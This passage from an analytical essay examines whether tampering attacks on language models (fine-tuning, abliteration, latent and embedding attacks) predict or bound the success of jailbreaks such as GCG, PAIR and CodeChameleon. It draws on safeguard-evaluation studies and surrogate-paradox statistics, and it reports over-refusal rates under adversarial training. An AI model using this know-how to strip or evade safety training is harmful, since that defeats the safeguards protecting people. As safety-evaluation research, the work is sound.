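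This comparison is unfair to tampering attacks in one respect, because prompt attacks used as predictors also counted toward the maximum being predicted, while tampering attacks did not. The researchers removed one prompt attack at a time from the possible predictors, but the target remained the maximum over all six. If GCG was both a predictor and the strongest attack on a model, the regression was partly predicting GCG's result from that same result.

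The comparison is also unfair to the prompt attacks. With one of the six removed, there are only 5 ways to choose four predictors from the remaining prompt attacks. Adding the six kinds of tampering attack raises this to 330, including the original 5. The best of the 330 can't be worse than the best of the 5, and it will usually be somewhat better by luck.

The same problem affects the researchers' list of the five most predictive sets of three attacks. All five contain at least one tampering attack, which the researchers take as support for probing a model in different ways. But only 20 of the 220 possible sets consist entirely of prompt attacks, so five sets drawn at random would all include a tampering attack about 62% of the time.

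The two biases act in opposite directions, and which is larger can't be determined from the published figures. A cleaner test would exclude the prompt attack being predicted from the predictors, choose the predictors using some unlearning methods, and score them on others. Che and colleagues suspect that their experiment understates the predictive value of tampering attacks for another reason. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlate at 0.88, and a new jailbreak may not resemble any known one so closely. This is plausible, but a new jailbreak may not resemble a tampering attack either.

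### Refusal-trained models

The second experiment also used nine versions of Llama 3. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was an "uncensored" version trained to comply with anything. This time, an automated grader called StrongREJECT scored how fully each model complied with harmful requests. This measure is closer to what people usually mean by a jailbreak than a multiple-choice test is.

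Fine-tuning outperformed the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight refusal-trained models but did worse on the uncensored one. So in both experiments, the bound failed on a model without a safeguard.

Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and the five prompt attacks. They attribute this to having only nine models. That explanation is reasonable, because a correlation across nine points has to exceed 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result neither supports pruning as a predictor of jailbreaks nor rules it out.

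The experiments also included Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. The success of tampering attacks correlated more strongly with Cascade's success than with that of simpler attacks, even though the tampering attacks used only a single turn. This is odd, and chance could partly explain it, since the experiments compared several tampering attacks on just nine models.

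However, tampering attacks were generally no more successful than Cascade, the strongest prompt attack in the refusal experiment. This may be the most important unfavourable result in the study. In the talk, Casper proposed that resistance to a few steps of fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case for a closed model, meaning a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. That argument requires fine-tuning to get at least as much out of the model as the best jailbreak does.

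### Eight methods instead of 65 models

An evaluator judging whether fine-tuning will bound jailbreaks against a new method should count the methods tested rather than the checkpoints, and by that count the evidence looks much weaker.

Suppose the bound fails for a share p of all safeguards. The chance of seeing at most one failure among n independent safeguards is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The highest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is a one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The table gives these limits. A method counts as a failure if any of its checkpoints is an exception, so the five exceptions to the private attack could represent anywhere from one to five failed methods.

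| Attack to be bounded | Unit | Failures | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five prompt attacks | Model | 1 of 65 | 7% |
| Best of five prompt attacks | Method | 1 of 8 | 47% |
| Private attack | Model | 5 of 65 | 15% |
| Private attack, exceptions in one method | Method | 1 of 8 | 47% |
| Private attack, exceptions in five methods | Method | 5 of 8 | 89% |

The checkpoints add some information, so a fair limit lies between the figure for models and the figure for methods. For a question about new methods, it is probably closer to the figure for methods. Even eight may overstate the number of independent methods, because RMU + LAT is an extension of RMU. The limits also assume that future safeguards will resemble these eight, which are all unlearning methods on one small model.

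In a rough check using the published scores, the points added by the best tampering attack and by the best prompt attack correlate at 0.41 across the eight methods (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.87). Most of that correlation comes from ELM, which was the most vulnerable to both, and without ELM it falls to 0.08. The check uses whichever tampering attack worked best on each model, so it doesn't test pruning or harmless fine-tuning alone, which were the better predictors in the full data.

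Anyone can do the full version of this check, because Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) released the 64 models they trained, with a file of evaluation results for all of them, on *LLM GAT*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A reanalysis would first choose one checkpoint per method by a rule fixed beforehand, such as the last checkpoint or the one with the highest unlearning score. It would then relate each method's resistance to pruning to its resistance to each prompt attack separately, report the slope as well as the correlation, and predict each method's result from the other seven. It should also identify the checkpoints where a prompt attack outperformed fine-tuning, and by how many points.

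Eight methods would still be too few to establish that pruning works, since even an observed correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.98. But the reanalysis could quickly reveal if a proxy only tracks training progress. Researchers could then add safeguards to the collection, and *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit of tampering attacks, defences and standard tests, should make that easier.

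Perhaps more valuably, researchers could also run a new jailbreak from 2026 on all 64 released models to test how well the old pruning results predict its success. The models' weights are fixed and their tampering results are on record, so any jailbreak invented since then is strictly a later attack.

### Tests on larger, closed models

Che and colleagues acknowledge that models not derived from this version of Llama 3 may behave differently. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on larger models in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. They attacked models that customers could fine-tune through a paid service, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They used StrongREJECT to score the answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible).

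The strongest attack, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak, scored 0.8 or more. Three published prompt methods, one of them tested in four versions, all scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. Fine-tuning therefore outperformed the prompt attacks on large commercial models too, at an average cost of about $50 per run.

How well fine-tuning bounds the success of prompt attacks depends on the fine-tuning attack. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples alone gave a score of about 0.35, and small changes to the examples doubled it. An evaluator who ran only the first attack would have had a bound that a good prompt attack might exceed, because that attack did not remove enough of GPT-4o's safeguard. The bound was weak for a different reason in the Llama models, which had no safeguard.

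Murphy and colleagues also found that jailbreaks which work better as prompts tend to make stronger fine-tuning attacks. Each point in their comparison is a different jailbreak on the same model. The correlation can therefore help an evaluator choose a strong attack, but it does not show that a model which resists fine-tuning better will also resist jailbreaks better. They caution that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that work well as prompts alone.

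### Whether latent adversarial training protected models

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave well even when an attacker disturbs its internal activations to make it behave badly. It therefore directly targets the surrogate, resistance to latent attacks. If that is a good surrogate for resistance to jailbreaks, models trained this way should also withstand jailbreaks that weren't used in training.

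In the unlearning experiment, adding LAT to RMU made no visible difference to how much the attacks raised scores. Prompts added 7 points with LAT and 8 without it, while tampering added 32 and 31. The version with LAT had forgotten less before the attacks, so it scored higher after both kinds.

The results against jailbreaks are better but uneven. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, report results for six jailbreak methods against a model trained with LAT. Four of them succeeded on 2% of requests or fewer, one on 30% and one on 75%, so the average of 18% isn't representative of any of them. A targeted version of the training, in which the attacker pushes the model toward a specific harmful answer, reduced the two high figures to 13% and 30%.

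In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested targeted LAT on three models against seven jailbreaks. The table shows results for two of these, GCG and CodeChameleon, which hides a harmful request in a coding task. Scores are StrongREJECT averages on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused.

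| Model | Training | GCG | CodeChameleon | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 49.9 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| | Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| | Target-free LAT | 1.3 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 29.8 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| | Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| | Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 63.3 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| | Targeted LAT | 9.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
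| | Target-free LAT | 3.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

Training with targeted LAT cut GCG's score by about 85% on all three models, but CodeChameleon's by only 12% to 15%. On Mistral, CodeChameleon went from the weakest of the seven attacks to the strongest. The highest score of any attack on Mistral still fell from 74.7 to 22.8, so an attacker who could use any of the seven was much worse off. But an evaluator who had judged the training by GCG would have expected a highest score near 10. The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests, and some of the added safety may come from this broader tendency to refuse.

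Chen and colleagues think targeted LAT fell short because its attacker always pushes the model toward the same kind of harmful answer. Their "target-free" method searches for many disturbances at once and rewards them for having different effects. It brought CodeChameleon's score below 9 on all three models. In a follow-up on Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar disturbances protected the model as well as all 512 did, which suggests variety mattered more than number.

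These results don't show how LAT holds up against attacks invented later. The newest of the seven jailbreaks, CodeChameleon, came out a few months before targeted LAT, and the target-free method followed more than two years after that. The training data didn't include the attacks, but the researchers knew about them. Casper, who helped develop LAT, said in the talk that the method had helped but hadn't solved the problem the way he had hoped.

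The target-free results also matter to evaluators, because a latent attack that searches for a single disturbance may find only failures that resemble plain compliance and miss those that a coding jailbreak produces. Running several dissimilar disturbances would take more work, but it would make the proxy more likely to reveal a safeguard that stops most jailbreaks but is weak against one.

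## Why a proxy attack and real jailbreaks can come apart

A correlation across past safeguards shows how well a proxy attack's success has predicted the success of real jailbreaks. To judge whether the prediction will hold for the next safeguard, an evaluator also needs to know why it held for earlier ones. The worst failure is a safeguard that makes the proxy attack less successful but real jailbreaks more successful.

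Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, a term Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) introduced in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. They defined it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment still worsens the outcome. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several accepted definitions of validity, including principal surrogacy.

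In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele worked out what a reversal requires. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, summarise his conditions, at least one of which must hold:

- The treatment has a direct effect on the outcome that opposes its effect through the surrogate.
- Something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome (confounding).
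- The treatment changes the surrogate in some patients, but the surrogate affects the outcome in different patients (a failure of transitivity).

### A safeguard that makes jailbreaks easier

Here is an invented example in which an evaluator runs a proxy attack and a later jailbreak on the same requests.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that resist the proxy | 25% | 75% |
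| Of those, share that resist the jailbreak | 80% | 50% |
| Of the others, share that resist the jailbreak | 40% | 10% |
| All requests that resist the jailbreak | 50% | 40% |

The last row is a weighted average, which is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 without the safeguard and 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40 with it.

The safeguard triples the share of requests on which the proxy fails, but it lowers the share on which the jailbreak fails by 10 percentage points. The proxy still looks informative because, with or without the safeguard, the jailbreak is 40 percentage points more likely to fail on requests where the proxy fails than on those where it succeeds.

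The relative effect, which divides the effect on the outcome by the effect on the surrogate, is −10 / 50 = −0.2. For the proportion explained, the evaluator compares requests with the same proxy result. The safeguard lowers jailbreak resistance by 30 points among requests that resist the proxy and by 30 points among the others, so

PE = (−10 − (−30)) / (−10) = −2

If PE were a proportion, this would mean that the proxy explains −200% of the safeguard's effect. That effect has two parts. With the safeguard, 50 more requests in every hundred resist the proxy, and each of these is 40 points more likely to resist the jailbreak, which adds 20 points. The safeguard's remaining effect subtracts 30 points, so the total is −10, and PE is 20 divided by −10. If the remaining effect subtracted 19 points instead of 30, the total would be +1 and PE would be 20. If it subtracted 21, the total would be −1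 and PE would be −20. A two-point difference in the remaining effect would therefore move PE from 2,000% to −2,000%.

### An opposing direct effect

The simplest explanation of the table is that the safeguard protects refusals against fine-tuning, which also helps against jailbreaks, but opens a new weakness that only jailbreaks exploit. For example, the training might make the model rely on a few suspicious words to recognise a harmful request. Those cues could survive fine-tuning, but an attacker could get around them by rewording the request. Similarly, the high dose of epoetin raised kidney patients' red cell counts but also caused clots.

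Researchers have found such a trade-off between two tampering attacks. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed that an attacker can often stop a model from refusing by removing a single pattern, called a refusal direction, from its activations. The attacker finds the direction by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that models trained with latent adversarial training resisted this attack better when the direction came from another model, but were more vulnerable when it came from their own activations. The training concentrated refusal mainly in two patterns, rather than spreading it across many as the researchers had expected, and this made refusal easier to remove.

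An evaluator who attacked every model with the same borrowed direction would therefore have overestimated how well this training worked. Neither attack was a jailbreak, so the result doesn't show that the training made jailbreaks easier.

### Confounding by the requests

The figures in the invented example also fit a quite different explanation. Suppose that no request loses its resistance to the proxy when the developer adds the safeguard. The requests then fall into three groups, and both of these accounts produce exactly the table above:

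| Requests | Share | Jailbreak resistance if there is a direct effect | Jailbreak resistance if there is confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist the proxy with or without the safeguard | 25% | 80% → 50% | 80% → 80% |
| Resist the proxy only with the safeguard | 50% | 40% → 50% | 55% → 35% |
| Never resist the proxy | 25% | 40% → 10% | 10% → 10% |

In the account with confounding, the two attacks tend to succeed or fail together because the model contains little information about the subjects in the top row and a great deal about those in the bottom row. The safeguard changes the results only in the middle row, where it blocks the proxy attack and makes the jailbreak more successful.

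PE is −2 and RE is −0.2 in both accounts, but a developer should respond differently to each. With a direct effect, the developer should keep the gain against the proxy and look for the side effect, whereas with confounding the gain is worthless. An evaluator can find out which account is true by running both attacks on each request, with and without the safeguard, and sorting the requests into the three rows.

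### Damage to the model's abilities

The most likely confounder is general damage to the model, because a model that can barely answer won't give useful harmful answers under any attack. Suppose an evaluator validates a proxy on ten safeguards, several of which leave the model unable to write properly. Both the proxy and the jailbreaks will do badly against the damaged models and better against the rest, which produces a strong correlation. The evaluator may then trust the proxy on a safeguard that leaves the model's abilities intact, even though the data contain little evidence about such safeguards.

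Two of the eight unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested damaged the model in this way. The original model scored 0.78 on a test of conversational fluency. GradDiff reduced the score to 0.13 and TAR to 0.12, while the other six methods left it between 0.68 and 0.78. Prompt attacks recovered almost nothing from either model. Tampering restored most of the hazardous-biology score that GradDiff had removed, but little of what TAR had removed.

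Lost fluency probably doesn't explain all of this resistance. The biology test was multiple choice, and on a general multiple-choice test the two models still scored 0.52 and 0.54, compared with 0.64 for the original, so they could still answer many questions that didn't require writing. The damage also doesn't seem to have created the weak correlation between the best tampering attack and the best prompt attack across the eight methods, because leaving out both damaged models only changes it from 0.41 to 0.47 on the published scores. The damage would matter more in a test that graded written answers, as most jailbreak tests do.

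*TamperBench* found a similar loss in a version of TAR trained to refuse harmful requests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge and reasoning, the TAR model scored about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. About 0.08 of that 0.27 drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. With TAR, the highest harmfulness score that any attack achieved was 0.12 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that reduction may have come from the model being less capable.

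But damage doesn't always produce resistance. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet after malicious tampering these models still had average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. The attack's own training may have repaired some of the damage, or the grader may have given high marks to answers that were of little practical use. An evaluator therefore can't correct for damage by assuming that it always makes attacks less successful.

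The proxy attack can also damage the model. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, removed the safeguards from a Qwen and a Llama model in three ways: fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and abliteration, which edits the weights to remove a refusal direction. All three brought the models close to the maximum harmfulness score of 5.

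The fine-tuned Llama, however, had lost most of its other abilities. Its score fell from 76.9 to 2.4 on school maths problems and from 68.3 to 0 on a coding test. It gave harmful answers that passed Kabir and Tiganj's validity check to 31% of requests, compared with 60% after abliteration and 66% after reinforcement learning. An evaluator who used fine-tuning as the proxy would have found less than half as many valid harmful answers as reinforcement learning produced.

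Kabir and Tiganj trained each model only once. They also had to fine-tune for longer to match the harmfulness of the other methods, and the extra training may have caused some of the damage. Comparisons of safeguards could have the same problem. A stronger safeguard may take more fine-tuning to remove, and if the extra fine-tuning damages the model, the safeguard will appear to have suppressed more knowledge than it did.

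### A failure of transitivity

A reversal can occur without a direct effect or a confounder if a safeguard changes the proxy's success on one set of requests, but the proxy's success affects jailbreaks on a different set.

Suppose that half of the requests concern chemistry and half concern hacking. A developer trains the model to forget hazardous chemistry, which raises resistance to the proxy by 60 points on the chemistry requests. The training also disturbs older refusal training, which lowers resistance to the proxy by 20 points on the hacking requests. On average, resistance to the proxy rises by 20 points.

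Now suppose that jailbreakers paste the missing chemistry into their prompts, so they don't need fine-tuning to recover it. Resistance to the proxy then has no effect on jailbreak resistance for chemistry requests, but on hacking requests, resistance to the proxy makes a request 50 points more likely to resist the jailbreak. The safeguard does nothing for chemistry and lowers jailbreak resistance on hacking requests by 0.20 × 50 = 10 points, an overall fall of 5 points. An evaluator who averaged the two effects, 0 and 50 points, might instead expect a rise of 0.20 × 25 = 5 points.

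Both averages are correct, but multiplying them gives the wrong sign because the safeguard works on one subject and the proxy is informative about the other. Developers often build safeguards for a single subject, so an evaluator who averages over several subjects should watch for this problem.

### Safeguards outside the model

A proxy can also make the opposite error and miss a real improvement. Filters and account controls surround a closed model without changing it, so fine-tuning the model gives the same result whether they are there or not. A jailbreak succeeds against the deployed system with probability

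P(prompt passes the input filter) × P(model complies, given that it passed) × P(answer passes the output filter, given that the model complied)

and a tampering attack on the bare model can provide information only about the middle term.

Suppose fine-tuning, the proxy, succeeds on 90% of requests and jailbreaks succeed on 60%. The developer then adds filters that stop 95% of the successful jailbreaks, which reduces their success rate to 3%. Fine-tuning still succeeds on 90%, so α is 0 and β is 57 points. The relative effect is undefined because it requires dividing by zero, and PE is 0 because the proxy accounts for none of the improvement. An evaluator who relied on the proxy would conclude that the filters had no effect.

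Account controls are harder still to include, because they may make a jailbreak harder to develop without changing how often the finished jailbreak works. If an attacker needs 200 detectable attempts to develop a jailbreak, and the model's developer bans each account after 10, the attacker needs 20 accounts. That may stop a novice, but it would not appear in the finished prompt's attack success rate, let alone in the result of fine-tuning.

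A proxy attack could succeed more often even though the deployed system had become safer. This could happen if a developer added a filter and trusted it enough to relax the model's refusal training, so that the model refused fewer harmless requests.

Evaluators can test the filters separately, but they shouldn't multiply success rates from separate tests without checking that the tests used the same prompts. A prompt written in code might pass an input filter but confuse the model so much that its answer is useless. Another disguise might get past both the filter and the model's refusals. The formula requires the model's compliance rate on prompts that have passed the filter, which may be higher or lower than its rate on jailbreaks in general.

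### How likely a reversal is

Past safeguards can provide a rough probability of a reversal. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a method by Elliott and colleagues that treats the effects on the surrogate and the outcome as a pair drawn from a bivariate normal distribution. If a new safeguard improves resistance to the proxy by s points, the probability that it makes jailbreaks easier is

Φ( −[m_T + ρ(σ_T / σ_S)(s − m_S)] / [σ_T √(1 − ρ²)] )

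Here m_S and m_T are the average effects of past safeguards on resistance to the proxy and to jailbreaks, σ_S and σ_T are the standard deviations of those effects, ρ is the correlation between them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This version assumes the evaluator measured s exactly.

Suppose past safeguards raised resistance to the proxy by 30 points on average and resistance to jailbreaks by 10, where both gains have a standard deviation of 15 and their correlation is 0.6. A new safeguard that raises resistance to the proxy by 30 points then has a 20% chance of making jailbreaks easier. If it raises resistance to the proxy by 50 points, the chance falls to 3%.

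The average effect can matter more than the correlation. A safeguard with a gain of 30 points would still have a 6% chance of a reversal if the correlation were 0.9 and everything else stayed the same. The chance would be 0.6% if the correlation were 0.6 but the average gain against jailbreaks were 30 points. An evaluator worried mainly about reversals may therefore prefer a mediocre proxy for a type of safeguard that usually works well to an excellent proxy for a type that barely works. Both probabilities assume that the new safeguard comes from the same population as the old ones.

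### Whether tampering and jailbreaks share a mechanism

If a proxy attack and a jailbreak exploit the same weakness inside the model, a safeguard that repairs the weakness should hinder both. An evaluator would then have some reason to trust the proxy on a new safeguard. The research so far offers better evidence that different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness than that jailbreaks and fine-tuning do.

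Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared the activations of four chat models on harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. For each type of jailbreak, from role-play to the meaningless strings that GCG produces, they averaged the difference at a middle layer to get a "jailbreak vector". They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it answered requests that used other types.

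After subtracting any one of the vectors, at most 14% of previously successful jailbreaks still worked on average, and for most vectors the figure was under 5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left between 57% and 71% working, and sometimes reduced success only by garbling the answer. This is good evidence that one intervention can block many jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they all work the same way, because pushing a model firmly towards refusal might block a jailbreak whatever its mechanism.

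*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found much less in common among jailbreaks. It trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, leaving out one of ten attack types each time. On the omitted type, the probes' average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many did worse than random guessing. The two studies are compatible if jailbreaks disturb the model in different ways at first but all eventually weaken refusal.

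Fine-tuning attacks differ even from one another. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, each with ten training examples. One set contained harmful answers, and the other trained the model to introduce itself under a new identity. Both attacks raised the model's harmfulness score from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5.

Leong and colleagues then traced how each attacked model handled a harmful request. In the model trained on harmful answers, the signal that marked a request as harmful faded after the 19th layer. In the model with the new identity, the signal stayed about as clear as in the original, but the model no longer acted on it. A safeguard that protected only this signal might block the attack that trains on harmful answers but not the one that changes the model's identity. Leong and colleagues studied a single model, but Che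 and colleagues cite their work as a reason to doubt how far tampering attacks and jailbreaks resemble each other.

Kabir and Tiganj found a similar divergence in newer models. Putting the original refusal direction back largely repaired the abliterated models, partly repaired those trained by reinforcement learning, and did almost nothing for the fine-tuned ones. Asking the Qwen models to reflect on safety before answering reduced the harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 for the one trained by reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 for the fine-tuned one. On Llama, the scores fell by similar amounts, from 5.0 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 for fine-tuning, although Kabir and Tiganj present the difference between the two methods as general.

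Two results from 2025, both reviewed in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, also complicate earlier work on the refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found that many different directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful. Ball and colleagues had found that effective jailbreaks usually made the model represent a request as less harmful. But one of their two measures came from the end of the instruction, where other researchers locate the decision to refuse, so it may have partly measured refusal.

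*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a core shared by different kinds of refusal from features specific to a subject or style. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) summarises similar findings for eleven categories of refusal in two models. Each category had a geometrically distinct direction, but the directions were about equally effective at changing the models' behaviour. A latent attack or abliteration that suppresses the shared core is therefore a plausible proxy for jailbreaks that weaken refusal in general, but it may miss a jailbreak that exploits a weakness in a single category.

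Developers can also change the mechanism on purpose. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a model with several refusal directions, each of which can cause a refusal without the others. No jailbreak tested on the model suppressed all of them at once. Abliterating a single direction would also fail against such a model, so the proxy and the jailbreaks would give the same result. A simpler version of the training produced directions that depended on one another, and removing them one by one raised attack success from 0% to 97%. An evaluator who removed only the first direction could easily have mistaken the weaker model for the stronger one.

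Nearly all of this research is about refusal, but the best evidence that tampering predicts prompt attacks comes from unlearning. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, so a refusal direction may have little to do with whether it withstands an attack. An evaluator therefore can't combine the two bodies of evidence into one argument. A shared mechanism is a reason to test a proxy on a type of safeguard, but the evaluator should still run the test.

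### Checks for each cause

VanderWeele proposed three questions, one for each condition, to help medical researchers judge the danger of being misled by a surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review that lists them, allows more confidence in a surrogate if the answer to each is "probably not", but describes this judgement as subjective. An evaluator of language models can ask the same questions and replace much of the judgement with measurements on held-out jailbreaks.

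| Possible cause | What to run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing direct effect | Both attacks on each request, with and without the safeguard | Jailbreaks succeed more often on requests where the proxy's result did not change |
| Differences between requests | The same requests on a version of the model trained only to be helpful | The association disappears among requests that this version can answer well |
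| Damaged ability | Harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same subjects, before and after each attack | The model does worse on these too |
| Failure of transitivity | Separate results for each subject and type of request | The safeguard helps against the proxy in one group, and the proxy predicts jailbreaks in another |
| Safeguards outside the model | The same jailbreaks on the bare model and on the full deployment | Jailbreak success differs and the proxy's success does not |
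| Different mechanisms | A second tampering attack that works differently, such as abliteration alongside fine-tuning | The two attacks rank the safeguards differently |

As an additional control for damage, similar to a placebo, the evaluator can train a copy of the model on irrelevant text, without any safety training, until it does as badly on harmless questions as the protected model. If the proxy attack elicits as little from this copy as from the protected model, its result is no evidence that the safeguard works. The evaluator should also check whether the harmful answers are correct and usable, as Kabir and Tiganj did, because a compliant tone alone can earn a high harmfulness score.

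A statistical test can supplement these checks. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions that researchers can test on observed data. If the conditions hold, they rule out a reversal. If they fail, the data are consistent with a reversal but do not prove one. Further analysis of the same results cannot settle the question, so the evaluator needs to run more jailbreaks on the protected model.

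## Using a tampering attack as an upper bound

A tampering attack might show how often jailbreaks could succeed at most, even if it cannot predict how often they will succeed. Che and colleagues take this idea from safety engineering, where engineers test a structure under more stress than they expect in use. If they know a building can carry several times its intended load, they don't need to predict the exact weight of its contents.

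For language models, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who can change a model's weights or activations can do everything that someone limited to prompts can do, and more.
2. An attacker with more options succeeds at least as often.
3. So a model that withstands tampering will also withstand jailbreaks, including those nobody has invented yet.

Write P for the set of all prompt attacks, W for the set of all tampering attacks and s(a) for the success rate of attack a. If W includes everything in P, then

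(largest s(a) in P) ≤ (largest s(a) in W)

This is true for attackers, because having the weights never makes them worse off. They can leave the weights unchanged and use a jailbreak. But an evaluator measures the success rates of a few particular attacks, perhaps combined with the jailbreaks known today, rather than the largest success rate in W. An attacker next year will also have any jailbreaks discovered by then, and the inequality cannot show whether those will succeed more often than the tampering attacks the evaluator ran.

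The comparison with buildings is also imperfect because attacks differ in kind, while loads differ only in size. A floor that holds ten tonnes will hold five, but surviving one attack does not guarantee surviving another, even when both are tampering attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning failed against simpler methods.

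### Embedding attacks and prompts of the same length

Embedding attacks come closest to a guarantee. A model looks up each token's embedding in a table, so a prompt of n tokens becomes a sequence of n rows. In an unrestricted embedding attack, the attacker can put any numbers in those n positions, including the rows for any prompt of that length. Write E(x) for the embeddings of prompt x and g(e) for the harm in the model's answer to embeddings e. Then

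(largest g(E(x)) for prompts x of n tokens) ≤ (largest g(e) for any e with n positions)

The bound covers every jailbreak of n tokens, including those no one has thought of, but not longer ones. An attack on 20 positions therefore gives no bound on many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with hundreds of examples.

In practice, evaluators limit how far each embedding may move from its starting point. If the limit is 0.5 and the nearest other token is at a distance of 1, the permitted region contains only the prompt the attack started from, so the bound covers only that prompt.

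The search is also imperfect, because the attacker adjusts the embeddings step by step and stops at a good disturbance that may be far from the best one. The result is only a lower bound on the right side of the inequality, so it could be smaller than the left side. This happens in practice. *TamperBench* reports that an embedding attack raised harmfulness only mildly, compared with fine-tuning, on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

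An evaluator who removes the size limit and searches for longer can end up encoding the answer in the disturbance itself, and the model's reply then shows only what the evaluator already knew. Che and colleagues guarded against this by using the same disturbance for every question, so their bound doesn't cover jailbreaks tailored to a single request.

### Fine-tuning as an empirical bound

Fine-tuning does not include prompting as a special case, even in this limited sense. A large enough change to the weights could perhaps make a model answer a plain request as it would have answered a jailbreak. But a few steps of training on biology papers might not produce that change, and an evaluator cannot train a model to imitate a jailbreak that nobody has written. The case for using fine-tuning as an upper bound therefore depends on past comparisons, such as one in which it did at least as well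 as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models.

Other comparisons have found the opposite. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a defence called PATCHER and compares it with four others on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers fine-tuned each protected model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. They also ran the prompt attacks GCG, PAIR and ICA, the last of which puts examples of harmful answers in the prompt. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

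| Defence | Fine-tuning | GCG | ICA | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 53.5% | 12.0% | 95.5% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 85.0% | 52.5% | 99.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 44.0% | 9.0% | 85.5% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 67.5% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 53.5% |

PAIR did better than fine-tuning against all five defences. An evaluator who used fine-tuning's 18.2% success rate against PATCHER as an upper bound would have set the bound 35 points too low. Some of the gap probably comes from the fine-tuning data, four fifths of which were harmless, and from PAIR's ability to revise a prompt and try again. Fine-tuning on Toxic-DPO, a different set of harmful examples, succeeded on 71.4% of requests against PATCHER, more than PAIR did, but PAIR still did better against the other four defences.

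Yet fine-tuning ranked these defences fairly well. Its success rates in the table correlate with PAIR's at 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.99) and with GCG's at 0.87. Much of this correlation comes from PATCHER, and without it the figures fall to 0.70 and 0.60. Che and colleagues found roughly the reverse for unlearning, where harmful fine-tuning was a good bound but a poor predictor. An evaluator therefore can't assume that fine-tuning will serve the same purpose for a new recipe or a new type of safeguard.

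Prompts can also supply dangerous information that a model doesn't know. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove material about dangerous biology. The models withstood long fine-tuning attacks, but they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Fine-tuning a model and then asking it plain questions tests what it knows, but not what it can do with a document that the attacker provides.

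### When every model fails the test

Even a bound that always held would be useful only if some models passed. *TamperBench* covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which have published defences. It tests each model against eight kinds of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and one embedding attack. For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 settings, such as different learning rates, for a total of about 7,560 runs.

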